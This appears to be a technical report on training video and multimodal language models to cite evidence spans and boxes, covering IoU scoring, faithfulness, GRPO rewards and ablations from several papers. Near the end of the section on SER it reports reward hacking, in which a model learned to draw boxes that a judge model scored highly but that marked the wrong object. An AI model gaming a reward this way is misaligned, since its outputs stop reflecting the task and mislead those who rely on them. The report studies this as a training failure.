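# Training Multimodal and Video Language Models on Annotated Evidence

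## What evidence supervision is and how cited support is scored

Evidence supervision is a way of training AI models that answer questions about videos and images. Each training example contains a question, an answer and a label marking where the evidence for the answer appears. The label is a start and end time in a video (an evidence span) and usually a box in an image (an evidence region). The model learns to identify this location either because it is part of the output the model must reproduce or because the model is rewarded for identifying it.

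A video language model takes video frames and a written question and produces a written reply. Such models can also summarise events and locate moments, according to *Agentic Video Understanding*, a survey of the field by Deng, Luo and Liu (2026). Most models work from a sample of the frames because computing power is limited. In a long video, the relevant event may occupy a small part of the footage, and a fixed sampling scheme can miss it.

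A training example might pair a cookery video with the question "What does the cook add to the pan after the onions?" The answer is garlic, and an annotator has marked the stretch from 20 to 30 seconds, when the garlic goes in. Answer-only training uses only the word "garlic". Evidence supervision trains the model on the marked times, sometimes without the answer. A model trained on both might reply "garlic, 22 to 34 seconds", where the times are its citation.

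A citation lets a person check an answer about a two-hour recording in a few seconds instead of two hours. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering* that when a model gives no verifiable evidence, it may be relying on language priors (expectations formed from text) or hallucinating, and its errors are nearly impossible to trace. They say this matters most in settings such as driving and the analysis of medical procedures.

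The benefit depends on whether the model based its answer on the cited part of the video. If the clip plainly shows garlic going into the pan, the checker can confirm that one answer however the model arrived at it. But if the answer is wrong or the clip is ambiguous, the checker may be studying frames that had no influence on the answer. Trusting the model after a hundred well-cited answers is also a mistake if it didn't get those answers from the clips it cited, because its success on those videos is then unconnected to its citations.

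An evaluation therefore has to measure three things separately: whether the answer is correct, how well the citation matches the annotation, and how much the answer depends on the cited evidence. Standard benchmarks cover the first two. In *When Does Temporal Grounding Help Video Reasoning?*, Shu, De Min and colleagues (2026) observe that each of these metrics scores one output on its own, so neither measures the link between the answer and the citation. They call the third measure, evidence dependence, "reliance" and define it as how much more an answer worsens when its evidence is removed than when an equal amount of other input is removed. Researchers estimate it with deletion tests.

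### Scoring the match with an annotation

The usual measure of localisation accuracy is intersection over union, or IoU. It divides the time that two spans share by the total time they cover together. In the cookery example the annotation runs from 20 to 30 seconds and the citation from 22 to 34. They share the 8 seconds from 22 to 30, and together they cover the 14 seconds from 20 to 34, so

IoU = 8 / 14 = 0.57.

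Identical spans score 1, and spans that do not overlap score 0. The calculation is the same for boxes in an image, but uses areas instead of seconds.

Most benchmarks turn this number into a pass or a fail. Recall at IoU 0.5 (R@0.5) is the share of questions whose predicted span has an IoU of at least 0.5, so the citation above passes. The threshold is a convention, and a useful citation can fall below it. A span from 24 to 27 seconds lies inside the annotation and may show the garlic clearly, but its IoU is 3 / 10 = 0.3, so it fails. Some benchmarks instead use intersection over prediction (IoP), which divides the shared time by the length of the cited span. The 3-second citation then scores 1, and the 22-to-34-second citation scores 8 / 12 = 0.67.

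A stricter score combines the two outputs, counting a question only if the answer is correct and the cited span clears the overlap threshold. This removes lucky answers with misplaced citations, but it doesn't test whether the model used the evidence it cited. Suppose the model replies "garlic, 22 to 34 seconds" and earns full credit. It may have recognised the garlic as it went into the pan. It may equally have seen chopped garlic on the board at second 5 and guessed the rest. Or it may have answered without using any frames, because garlic so often follows onions in recipes, and located the pan scene separately. All of these routes produce the same text and the same score.

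A model can predict even the correct span without finding the event. *Accuracy Is Not Evidence* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in temporal grounding, the task of saying when a described event happens, such as "another person is fixing a doorknob". A model can get the interval right by guessing without using the video or by learning the habits of one set of annotators. When Jin and colleagues replaced every frame with black, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still returned an interval for 12% of the test questions in Charades-STA, a standard dataset for the task. After fine-tuning on 2,400 annotated timestamps, it did so for 78%. On the real videos, always guessing the first ten seconds reached two thirds of the untuned model's accuracy. A rise in R@0.5 after training can therefore reflect both better perception and better guessing about where annotators tend to put their marks.

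### Plausible and faithful citations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) had already distinguished two properties of explanations for text models: plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model reached the prediction. They suggest that this combination may be the worst possible outcome, because the judge acts on the explanation.

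Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines apply to evidence spans. Evaluations of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because people cannot see the model's reasoning, or on human-provided labels, because these record what a model ought to have used. By that standard, IoU with an annotated span measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. So does a study in which people work better with the explanations than without them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust outputs with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights never reflected the model's reasoning.

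In this report, a citation is faithful if the model's answer depends on it. Video research does not always use the term this way. *EG-VQA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "evidence faithfulness" for whether the predicted evidence supports the answer in time and meaning, and scores it by comparison with reference annotations. Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a counterexample. There is no direct measurement of faithfulness, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on proxies with differing assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

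The best-known proxies come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages supporting each answer. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives its predicted answer on the full input x, and let r be the evidence the model cites. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

A large comprehensiveness score means that the model is much less confident when the cited evidence is removed. A small sufficiency score means that the model is nearly as confident with the cited evidence alone as with the full input. A faithful citation should produce both. If a model gives the answer "garlic" a probability of 0.90 on the whole video, 0.40 with the cited span cut out and 0.85 on the span alone, its comprehensiveness is 0.50 (0.90 − 0.40) and its sufficiency is 0.05 (0.90 − 0.85).

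These scores correspond to necessity and sufficiency, which are also properties of the data. Evidence is necessary if nobody could answer the question without it, and sufficient if it is enough on its own to answer the question. Evidence is often sufficient without being necessary. A film review may condemn the film in five separate sentences, each of them enough for a reader to judge its tone, so that no single one is necessary. In a video, the garlic may stay visible in the pan for another minute after the annotated ten seconds, so cutting those ten seconds would barely affect even a model that had relied on them. A low comprehensiveness score can therefore result from redundant footage as well as from an unfaithful citation. A high score is also ambiguous, because cutting a video may change a model's output whatever the cut contains. Careful studies compare the drop with that from a matched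 control, in which the same amount is deleted elsewhere in the same input.

DeYoung and colleagues also found that the more plausible of two word rankings for the same model can be the less faithful one. On film reviews, they ranked words by importance using either the model's attention weights, which govern how much each word contributes to later processing, or LIME, a method that varies the input and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. The attention ranking agreed better with the words people had marked, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of agreement. But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest weakened the prediction more, with an average comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.129 for attention, which means LIME's ranking was more faithful to the model.

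### NExT-GQA and the gap between answering and locating

Much of the concern about ungrounded answers in video question answering goes back to NExT-GQA, a dataset that Xiao, Yao and colleagues introduced in *Can I Trust Your Answer?* (2023). They kept the questions about causes and the order of events from NExT-QA, an existing collection of multiple-choice questions about everyday videos, and left out descriptive questions such as "where is this?", whose answers are often visible throughout the video. Thirty annotators worked for about two months, with at least two labelling each question, and produced 10,531 time segments for 8,911 question-answer pairs in 1,557 videos. A typical segment lasts about 7 seconds in a video of about 40 seconds. The dataset has segment labels only for the validation and test sets, because its purpose was to test whether models trained on answers alone had learned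 to find the relevant part of the video.

FrozenBiLM, the strongest model in the original comparison, answered 69.1% of the questions correctly, but it gave both a correct answer and a well-placed span on only 15.8% of all questions. Less than a quarter of its correct answers therefore came with a well-placed span. People who took a tenth of the test answered 93.3% correctly and did both on 82.1%. A span counted as well placed if its IoP was at least 0.5. This criterion suits the purpose because a short clip that shows the answer is enough to support it.

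These models did not output spans, so Xiao and colleagues inferred them from the attention weights, taking a window around the moment of highest attention. Some of the gap may therefore come from errors in inferring the spans, not from the models relying on the wrong part of the video. FrozenBiLM's spans reached an IoU of 0.5 on 4.4% of questions, below the 8.7% of a random baseline, probably because the attention windows were so short.

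Two further experiments avoid that difficulty. When the group trained the language component without any video, it still answered 56.7% of the questions correctly, so the wording of questions and options accounts for much of FrozenBiLM's score. When they gave the full model only frames from outside the annotated segments, its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.2%. This small drop could mean that the model makes little use of the video, but the videos also show little change of scene, so frames outside the annotation may contain the same clues. In either case, correct answers on this benchmark are weak evidence that a model used the annotated moment.

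Models can choose an answer because it fits the wording of a question, as one pair of questions about the same video shows. When asked why a baby picked up a present and moved to the sofa, the models correctly chose "unwrap it". When asked why torn wrapping paper lay on the floor near the sofa, they chose "man tears it", but a boy had thrown it there. Both questions can be answered from the same event, but the models could have guessed "unwrap" from the mention of a present and "tear" from the mention of torn paper.

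Newer models are still better at answering questions than at locating the evidence for their answers. Huang and colleagues asked models for open-ended answers together with timed descriptions of the supporting events, and credited a piece of evidence only if it matched a reference in both time and meaning. The best of the four commercial models they tested, GPT-5.6 Luna, answered 32.1% of questions correctly under strict marking and scored 10.6 out of 100 for evidence. Human participants scored about 56 on both. Wang and colleagues found that most open models did little better than chance when choosing the correct object outline from four candidates, and that high answer accuracy was not associated with good localisation. Results like these are the usual argument for evidence supervision. They show that citations are often wrong, but not whether correcting them would change what models base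 their answers on.

### Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce reference outputs one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one in the reference. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) defines the loss as the negative sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. The model's original training on text uses the same loss. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers normally exclude the prompt from the loss so that the model learns to write responses and not questions. In evidence supervision, the reference contains the times as text. SFT is poorly suited to learning time spans because, if the reference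 end time is 30 seconds, nothing built into the loss makes 31 a better answer than 75.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, works from the model's own attempts. The model produces a group of responses to one prompt, and a scoring rule or a separate model gives each response a reward r. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each response:

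advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If four responses receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the first two responses more likely and the last two less likely, while other terms limit the size of each update and keep the model close to a reference copy. If all four receive the same reward, the comparison provides no training signal. Because the reward applies to a finished response, it can include a graded quantity such as IoU, which can give partial credit for an inexact answer. In the basic version, every token in a response receives the same advantage. Training therefore makes a high-reward reply such as "garlic, 22 to 34 seconds" more likely as a whole, whether or not the model used the frames between those times to produce the word "garlic".

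## How evidence labels are turned into a training signal

Most systems use SFT first, then reinforcement learning. SFT teaches the model to write citations in a fixed format that a program can read, and reinforcement learning rewards the model when those citations are accurate. Some models write the citation and the answer in a single response. Others name a span of the video, receive it in more detail, and then answer.

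### Fine-tuning on responses that contain locations

For SFT, a developer writes the label into the reference response, such as "Between 20 and 30 seconds the cook adds garlic". The token loss does not favor a number that is slightly wrong over one that is far off, so some developers add a second loss. In *VGR*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model for still images whose reasoning contains boxes, each written as four coordinates between two special markers. A small extra network predicts the same box as continuous numbers, and its loss falls as the prediction approaches the labelled box. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, the model scored 67.7% with this loss and 65.5% without it.

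VGR also uses each box during reasoning. When the model writes the closing marker, the software copies stored image features from inside the box into the model's input before the model continues. Copying these features explains only a small part of the improvement. A comparable model without VGR's training scored 58.7% on ChartQA, while VGR without the copied features scored 66.2%.

### Rewarding overlap with the label

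Reinforcement learning uses the label only to score the model's responses. Suppose the model writes eight responses to the cookery question. A program extracts the times from each response and computes their IoU with the annotated interval, which runs from 20 to 30 seconds. It adds one point for a correct answer and one for the correct format, and GRPO compares the eight totals.

*DeepVideo-R1* (2025) has these three components but uses the IoU reward only for tasks that ask for a location. *Time-R1* (2025) applied GRPO to temporal grounding, where the span is the answer. Its reward was the sum of a format term and a modified IoU, according to *Beyond Scalar IoU* (2026). Shu and colleagues found that most models that cite a span and answer in one pass use reinforcement learning, rewarding either the answer alone or both the answer and the IoU.

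Plain IoU is 0 whenever a citation misses the labelled span completely, however close it is. A citation of 31 to 41 seconds scores the same as one of 300 to 310 seconds, although the first misses by only a second. If all eight replies miss, the IoU term is the same for each and can't be used to rank them. *TAR* (2025) therefore uses a "soft" IoU that still reflects the distance between two spans when they do not overlap.

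Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VideoTemp-o3*, were more concerned that a model would cite arbitrary spans to collect a little reward. They subtracted 0.1 from the reward whenever the IoU was below 0.1, which widens the gap between a miss and a hit but still gives all complete misses the same reward. On ReXTime, a question-answering benchmark with annotated spans, their model reached a mean IoU of 29.5% with the penalty, 26.2% with no IoU reward, and 23.8% with the plain IoU reward, so in this experiment the plain reward made localisation worse.

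### Cropping a span and watching it again

A model that answers in one pass has only the frames it first received, even if they miss the event, while a multi-turn model can request more. In *LongVT* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model previews the whole video and then calls a cropping function with a start and end time. The function returns that short clip, and the model either answers or tries another span.

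VideoTemp-o3 works the same way. It processes the video at a low frame rate, selects a span, and receives that span at a higher frame rate. The model's input then contains both the new frames and the earlier ones. For short videos, the model can answer directly without selecting a span.

When one of these exchanges has several crops, the early ones are usually wrong, and SFT on every turn would teach the model those mistakes too. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the loss only to the last two turns, which contain the correct span and the answer. When they applied it to all turns, mean IoU on ReXTime fell from 29.5% to 18.8% and answer accuracy from 74.4% to 70.6%.

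The rewards vary more between papers than the training procedure does. VideoTemp-o3 rewards the answer, the format and the overlap (IoU) with the labelled spans. *VideoZoomer* (2025) has no overlap term, so its reward needs no labelled spans. It adds a bonus for using the zoom function, but only if the final answer is correct, which discourages pointless zooming. *Video-MTR* (2025) adds rewards for individual turns, because a single reward at the end gives useful and useless crops the same credit. It takes examples from temporal grounding datasets, since most question-answering datasets have no labelled spans.

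Watching a clip again lets the cited span directly influence the answer, but the model can still answer without using it, because the input also contains the question and the frames from the first skim. A model that guessed "garlic" before zooming would earn the same VideoZoomer bonus as one that found the answer in the clip. Shu and colleagues note that several papers on multi-turn models report answers that don't use the retrieved clips.

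### Open-o3-Video: the data

*Open-o3-Video* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete training method for a model that answers in one pass. The model is built by further training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. As it reasons, it names the relevant objects and gives a box and a timestamp for each, then answers.

The SFT set has about 30,000 examples. Half are general video questions with written reasoning but no locations. The rest are 4,100 examples with time spans, 5,000 with boxes in still images and 5,900 new examples with both times and boxes. The reinforcement-learning set has about 36,000 examples: 15,000 general questions, 5,200 with time spans, 5,000 with boxes and 10,900 with both. The last group contains the same 5,900 new examples and 5,000 from the existing VideoEspresso dataset.

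Meng and colleagues made the new examples because existing datasets rarely included times, boxes and reasoning together. They started from videos that already had annotated time segments or detailed captions of particular regions. They gave each video and its annotation to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote a question, an answer and a chain of reasoning. It also chose one to five key frames and drew boxes around one to three objects in each.

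The team then filtered out boxes that covered more than 80% of the frame, because they barely narrow down an object's location. Next, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to confirm that each remaining crop showed the named object. A consistency check removed examples whose reasoning mentioned a time or box missing from the annotation. Finally, Qwen2.5-VL judged whether each sentence of reasoning matched the region it cited.

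These filters catch boxes around the wrong thing, but they do not show that the evidence is necessary. They may also favour easy examples. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is both the filter model and the base model for training, so objects it cannot recognise are likely to be removed from the data that might have taught it to recognise them.

During training, the model receives 16 evenly spaced frames, each with its timestamp, plus the annotated key frames, so the evidence is always visible. However, a frame at an irregular time could reveal the annotated moment, and the model might learn to rely on this clue instead of searching for the event. The clue is absent in ordinary use, where all the frames are evenly spaced.

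### Open-o3-Video: the reward

The reward for a response is a plain sum:

reward = accuracy + thinking + format.

The accuracy term is 1 or 0 for a multiple-choice question, a word-overlap score for a free-form answer, and IoU for locating a span or a box. The format term is 1 for a response with all the required markers, 0.5 for one with separate reasoning and answer sections but without the evidence markers, and 0 otherwise.

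The thinking term scores the citations inside the reasoning and has a temporal and a spatial part. If the label is a span, the temporal part is the share of cited timestamps that fall inside it. If the label is one or more exact times, each cited timestamp earns

exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is its distance in seconds from the nearest annotated time and σ sets how forgiving the reward is. The model receives the average over all its timestamps. With σ = 4, a 2-second error earns exp(−4/32) = 0.88. With σ = 1, the same error earns exp(−4/2) = 0.14.

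Meng and colleagues reduce σ from 4 to 1 during training. Early on, the model's timestamps may be off by 6 or 8 seconds. At σ = 4 these errors earn rewards of 0.32 and 0.14, so training can favour the closer guess, but at σ = 1 both earn almost nothing. The smaller σ works better later, when the errors have shrunk. Cutting an error from 2 seconds to half a second adds 0.75 to the reward at σ = 1, but only 0.11 at σ = 4. A gain of 0.11 has little influence when the accuracy and format terms in the same sum can each change by a whole point.

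The spatial part of the reward is the IoU between the cited box and the annotated box in the nearest labelled frame. The model earns it only if the timestamp is within 3 seconds of that frame. For example, the annotated box might surround the pan at 25 seconds. The pan may stay in the same place for the whole video, so a box around it at 70 seconds would match the label almost perfectly without showing the garlic going in. Because of the 3-second limit, the model earns no spatial reward for that box.

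The limit makes the early training of timestamps more important. If all of a model's timestamps are too far from the labeled times, it gets no reward for its boxes, however good they are, and so no signal for improving them. Meng and colleagues call this "spatial collapse". The σ used at the start of training gives more credit to inaccurate timestamps, which helps bring them within range.

When an example has labels for both time and place, the largest possible reward is 4. A wrong answer with perfect citations earns 3, and a right answer with useless citations in the correct format earns 2. The sum therefore encourages good answers and good citations separately, and no term depends on whether the cited frames influenced the answer.

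Meng and colleagues update the model with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which computes the same group-based advantage as GRPO but limits the size of each update for a whole response instead of token by token.

### What the training changed

The main test was V-STAR, a benchmark with questions about what happened in a video, then when and where the evidence appears. It also includes the last two questions in reverse order. Open-o3-Video answered 61.0% of the "what" questions correctly, compared with 33.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With "when" before "where", Open-o3-Video had a mean temporal IoU of 24.5%, compared with 15.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and a mean box IoU of 25.4%, compared with 17.0%. With "where" first, box IoU was much lower for both models, at 6.0% and 2.5%.

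V-STAR combines scores for answers, times and boxes into a simple average, mAM, and a logarithmic version, mLGM, which gives extra weight to high values. Open-o3-Video gained 14.4 points on mAM and 24.2 on mLGM. Better answers account for 9.2 of the 14.4 points, so the overall gains are weaker evidence of better localisation than they might seem.

Most of the improvement in answers did not require evidence in the reasoning. Meng and colleagues trained a text-only variant with no locations in its SFT reasoning and no thinking reward. It answered 58.6% of the "what" questions correctly, only 2.4 points below the full model, and scored 41.0 on mLGM, compared with 46.6 for the full model. The variant's training was not purely answer-only, however, because it still received the accuracy reward on grounding tasks and may have learned something about locations from it.

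The two effects are easier to tell apart with a newer base model, Qwen3-VL-4B. This training left its answer accuracy almost unchanged, going from 59.6% to 59.7%, but improved its citations, raising temporal IoU from 18.6% to 25.1% and box IoU from 26.8% to 31.2%.

Both stages of training contributed to the result on Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Training | mAM | mLGM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 22.4 |
| SFT only | 28.5 | 37.1 |
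| Reinforcement learning only (GSPO) | 30.4 | 40.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 32.8 | 45.3 |
| SFT, then GSPO | 33.7 | 46.6 |

The details of the reward mattered less. Removing the 3-second limit on box rewards lowered mLGM from 46.6 to 44.9. Holding σ at 4 lowered it to 45.2, and holding it at 1 lowered it to 44.5. The reasoning behind the design predicts the direction of these differences, but Meng and colleagues report one score per setting, so variation between training runs could account for some of the gap.

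The choice of data had a larger effect. Without examples that combined times and boxes, mLGM was 36.2. Adding VideoEspresso raised it to 43.6, and the 5,900 new examples brought it to 46.6. General video questions were also needed to preserve ordinary question answering. Without them, accuracy on the general benchmark VideoMME was 60.7%, below the base model's 62.4%. With 15,000 of them, it was 63.6%. Doubling that number did not raise VideoMME accuracy further and lowered mAM on V-STAR from 33.7 to 31.7.

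### Finding labels by searching for evidence

Labeling evidence by hand is slow even without drawing boxes, as the work on NExT-GQA showed, so developers increasingly have one model propose the evidence and another check it. Wang, Kang and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model write reasoning with boxes, but only 14% of its attempts passed their checks. They then trained a smaller model on the attempts that passed, which raised the pass rate to 40%, and ended up with 158,000 examples.

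For VideoTemp-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed a span and then answered the question from that clip alone. Liu and colleagues kept the example only if the answer was correct, which tests whether the evidence is sufficient. Shu and colleagues built a longer pipeline, RelyGen, which turns each question and answer into a description of the event to look for, finds clips with matching captions, and keeps a span only if two localisation models agree on it. Two more models then check that the span is both sufficient and necessary.

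In *VITED*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that may be scattered across a video. They divided each video into overlapping segments of five lengths, from a sixteenth of the video to the whole video. A vision-language model described the content of each segment that was relevant to the question, without answering the question. The later steps use these descriptions instead of the video.

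A text-only language model then selects a small set of promising descriptions and searches for the combination that best predicts the known answer. It starts with the four descriptions that individually make the correct answer most probable. It tries adding each of the other descriptions to these, keeps the four best combinations, or chains, and repeats this up to three times, stopping early if a chain gives the correct answer a probability above 0.7. In the cookery video, the model might give "garlic" a probability of 0.6 based on "the cook drops garlic into the pan", and adding "onions are frying" from an earlier segment might raise it to 0.8 by confirming the order of events. The language model rewrites the best chain as step-by-step reasoning with times, and the example enters the training set only if the model can choose the correct answer from that text.

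Lu and colleagues trained their model first to answer questions, then to write the evidence chain as well. Built on TimeChat, a video model designed to handle timestamps, it gave both a correct answer and a well-placed span on 27.6% of NExT-GQA questions, without any human-annotated evidence spans. An earlier system that used GPT-4 scored 26.8%. Accuracy on NExT-QA was 73.4%, compared with 71.1% after ordinary training on answers. With the stronger LLaVA-Video as the base, the difference on NExT-QA was only 0.2 points.

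The search has two weaknesses as a source of labels. Any error in the descriptions passes into the chain, and Lu and colleagues found that the vision-language model sometimes invented details or left out important ones. The search also rewards text that leads to the right answer, whether or not the evidence was needed. When a language model can guess the answer from the question and options, as it often can on NExT-QA, an irrelevant chain may pass the final check.

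Showing the correct answer to the model that writes the chains can make them less useful for training. In a simpler version of the method, a model wrote up to three chains directly and used the correct answer to choose among them. Training on these chains gave 74.6% on NExT-QA, slightly below the 75.3% from chains written without the answer. Lu and colleagues suggest that the answer encouraged the model to make up implausible evidence. Their full method, which uses the answer to select from existing descriptions, reached 76.1%.

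### A second model as judge

The methods above produce labels before training begins. In *SER*, Xia, Lai and colleagues (2026) instead have a second model judge the citations during training. Their method, Semantic Evidence Reward, responds to faults they see in pure overlap rewards. Several moments or regions may support the same answer, but an overlap reward counts only the annotated ones. A correct box may also surround an object that does not help answer the question.

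They also object that IoU is too sensitive to small shifts. If a 20-by-20-pixel box moves 5 pixels right and 5 down, its IoU with the original falls to 0.39. The same shift leaves a box ten times as wide and high with an IoU of 0.91. A slightly misplaced box around a clove of garlic would lose most of its reward, even though a person could still see what it showed.

In SER, each citation consists of an object, a box and a timestamp. The software finds the frame nearest the timestamp among those the model received, and shows the judge that frame with the box drawn on it, along with an enlarged crop. The judge also receives the question, the correct answer and the model's whole response. It gives one grade from A to E for relevance and another for how well the box fits. These grades become numbers (A is 1, B is 0.82, C is 0.55, D is 0.18 and E is 0), and the reward is their product, reduced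 if the timestamp is far from the frame. For example, a relevant object (A) in a slightly loose box (B), with a timestamp 1 second from the frame (a factor of 0.88), would earn 1 × 0.82 × 0.88 = 0.72.

SER scored 49.6 on V-STAR's mLGM, 3.0 points above Open-o3-Video. All figures below are percentages except the two overall scores, and the IoU columns are for questions where "when" comes before "where".

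| Model | Correct answers | Temporal IoU | Box IoU | mAM | mLGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.5 | 15.4 | 17.0 | 19.3 | 22.4 |
| Open-o3-Video | 61.0 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 33.7 | 46.6 |
| SER without the judge's reward | 60.0 | 26.3 | 12.4 | 31.2 | 43.3 |
| SER | 61.6 | 27.9 | 30.7 | 35.7 | 49.6 |

The comparison with Open-o3-Video does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the training data also differed. SER used about 27,000 temporal grounding examples in reinforcement learning, roughly five times as many as Open-o3-Video, and had a higher temporal IoU even without the judge. The last two rows are a better test of the reward, and in them the judge's main effect was on boxes.

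Xia and colleagues say SER can learn from ordinary questions and answers, without annotated boxes. The judge's reward needs no such boxes, but the answer reward used IoU wherever the task was to find a labelled span or box, and only about 13,000 of the 56,000 training examples were general video questions. Their experiments therefore do not show how well SER would work without location labels.

A judge can also introduce errors. It receives one still frame, so it cannot check movement or the order of events. For example, if the question is what went into the pan after the onions and the correct answer is garlic, the model might cite second 5, when chopped garlic is on the board. The judge may give this an A because it has the correct answer and the frame shows garlic. The reduction for a distant timestamp would not help, because it depends on the nearest frame the model received, not on when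 the event happened. The judge also receives the model's reasoning, so a persuasive but false account of the frame might raise the grade.

To check the judge, three graduate students from the research group graded 750 citations. Their average grades correlated at 0.71 with the judge's scores and only 0.17 with IoU. This is good evidence that the judge applies the grading scheme much as people do. But the students saw the same still images and correct answer as the judge, so they could have made the same mistakes about timing.

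Random errors in the grades mainly slow training, but a model can learn to exploit consistent ones. When Xia and colleagues doubled the weight of the judge's reward from 0.5 to 1, with the answer and format weights both at 1, box IoU on V-STAR fell from 18.5% to 0.5%. They interpret this as reward hacking, in which the model learned to draw boxes that the judge scored highly but that no longer marked the right object. Returning the judge's weight to 0.5 and doubling the answer weight gave the 30.7% in the table.

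## Ablations: training with and without the evidence signal

An ablation trains a model with and without one component, here the evidence labels or the reward for matching them, and compares the results. If everything else stays the same, any difference larger than the usual variation between training runs is the effect of that component. These experiments can show whether evidence labels improve citations, and whether better citations come with better or worse answers.

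### EG-VQA and its evidence score

One of the fullest ablations uses EG-VQA, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues that requires open-ended answers with timed descriptions of the evidence. It contains 11,838 questions on 2,067 videos averaging about three minutes. The videos come from three existing datasets with captioned segments. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers from these captions and listed the segments that supported each answer, copying their times and captions exactly. The questions cover what is visible, the order of events, why something happened, and what would have happened if one event had been different. The team used 8,949 questions for training and 2,889 for testing, with no video in both sets.

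Under the evidence score, EG-F1, a predicted piece of evidence can match a reference only if their IoU reaches one threshold and the similarity of their descriptions reaches another. A small language model turns each description into a vector that represents its meaning, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Each prediction can match at most one reference. If there are M matches, then

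precision = M / number of predictions

recall = M / number of references

EG-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the cookery question has two references, one for the onions going in and one for the garlic. A model lists three events, and only its garlic event matches a reference. The model's precision is 1/3, its recall is 1/2 and its EG-F1 is 0.4, or 40 on the 100-point scale that Huang and colleagues use. They average the score over three pairs of thresholds, from an IoU of 0.3 with a similarity of 0.5 to an IoU of 0.5 with a similarity of 0.75.

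Wording strongly affects this score. Three people who answered a sample of 200 questions averaged 56.34. With the IoU threshold at 0.3, they scored 84.6 when the similarity threshold was 0.5 and 47.7 when it was 0.75. They usually found the right moments but often described them differently from the reference captions.

### EG-Reasoner's reward and ablation

Huang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write its evidence, then its reasoning, then an answer. They call the result EG-Reasoner. Its reward is

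reward = 0.1 × format + 0.6 × evidence + 0.3 × answer.

A language model grades the answer as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or wrong (0). The evidence term is the sum of EG-F1 and a softer version without thresholds. The soft version is included because few predictions pass both thresholds early in training. It gives each matched pair partial credit equal to its IoU times its similarity. For example, a garlic event with an IoU of 0.57 and a similarity of 0.7 would fail a similarity threshold of 0.75 but earn 0.40 in soft credit. Each part of the evidence term can reach 1. After weighting, perfect evidence contributes 1.2 and a correct answer contributes 0.3.

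The ablation compares this reward with simpler kinds of training. Relaxed accuracy gives half credit for partly correct answers. Temporal F1 scores only the times, not the descriptions.

| Base model | Further training | Relaxed accuracy (%) | Temporal F1 | EG-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 27.96 | 13.86 | 3.33 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SFT | 24.47 | 20.29 | 4.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Reinforcement learning, no evidence reward | 36.17 | 15.81 | 4.21 |
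| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Reinforcement learning, strict evidence reward only | 37.96 | 15.33 | 3.62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Reinforcement learning, strict and soft evidence reward | 42.71 | 37.89 | 12.28 |
| VideoChat-R1-7B | None | 32.21 | 27.00 | 7.65 |
| VideoChat-R1-7B | Reinforcement learning, no evidence reward | 40.26 | 22.07 | 6.51 |

Rewarding only answers and format raised Qwen's accuracy by 8.2 points and barely changed its evidence. The full evidence reward added another 6.5 points of accuracy and nearly tripled EG-F1. SFT improved the evidence slightly but made the answers worse.

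VideoChat-R1 is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other researchers had already trained with rewards for locating events, so it started out better at locating evidence. Training it without the evidence reward raised its accuracy by 8 points but lowered its EG-F1 from 7.65 to 6.51. Answer-only training can therefore weaken a model's existing ability to locate evidence. Huang and colleagues did not train VideoChat-R1 with the evidence reward, so the main result comes from only one base model.

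The rise in EG-F1 is partly circular, because EG-F1 is also the strict part of the reward. The similarity term also rewards the model for imitating the captions of the three source datasets. But the model learned more than the captions' wording, since its temporal F1 more than doubled and it located evidence better than its base model on two other benchmarks. At the strictest thresholds, EG-Reasoner still scored only 3.1, compared with 36.7 for people.

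Answer accuracy is a more independent test because the evidence reward does not grade the answer, but better use of evidence is only one possible reason for the 6.5-point gain. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers from the same captions that the evidence reward trains the model to reproduce, so a model that imitates the captions may also phrase its answers more like the references. The variant with only the strict reward gained 1.8 points of accuracy while its evidence scores fell slightly, which suggests accuracy can change by that much for reasons other than better use of evidence.

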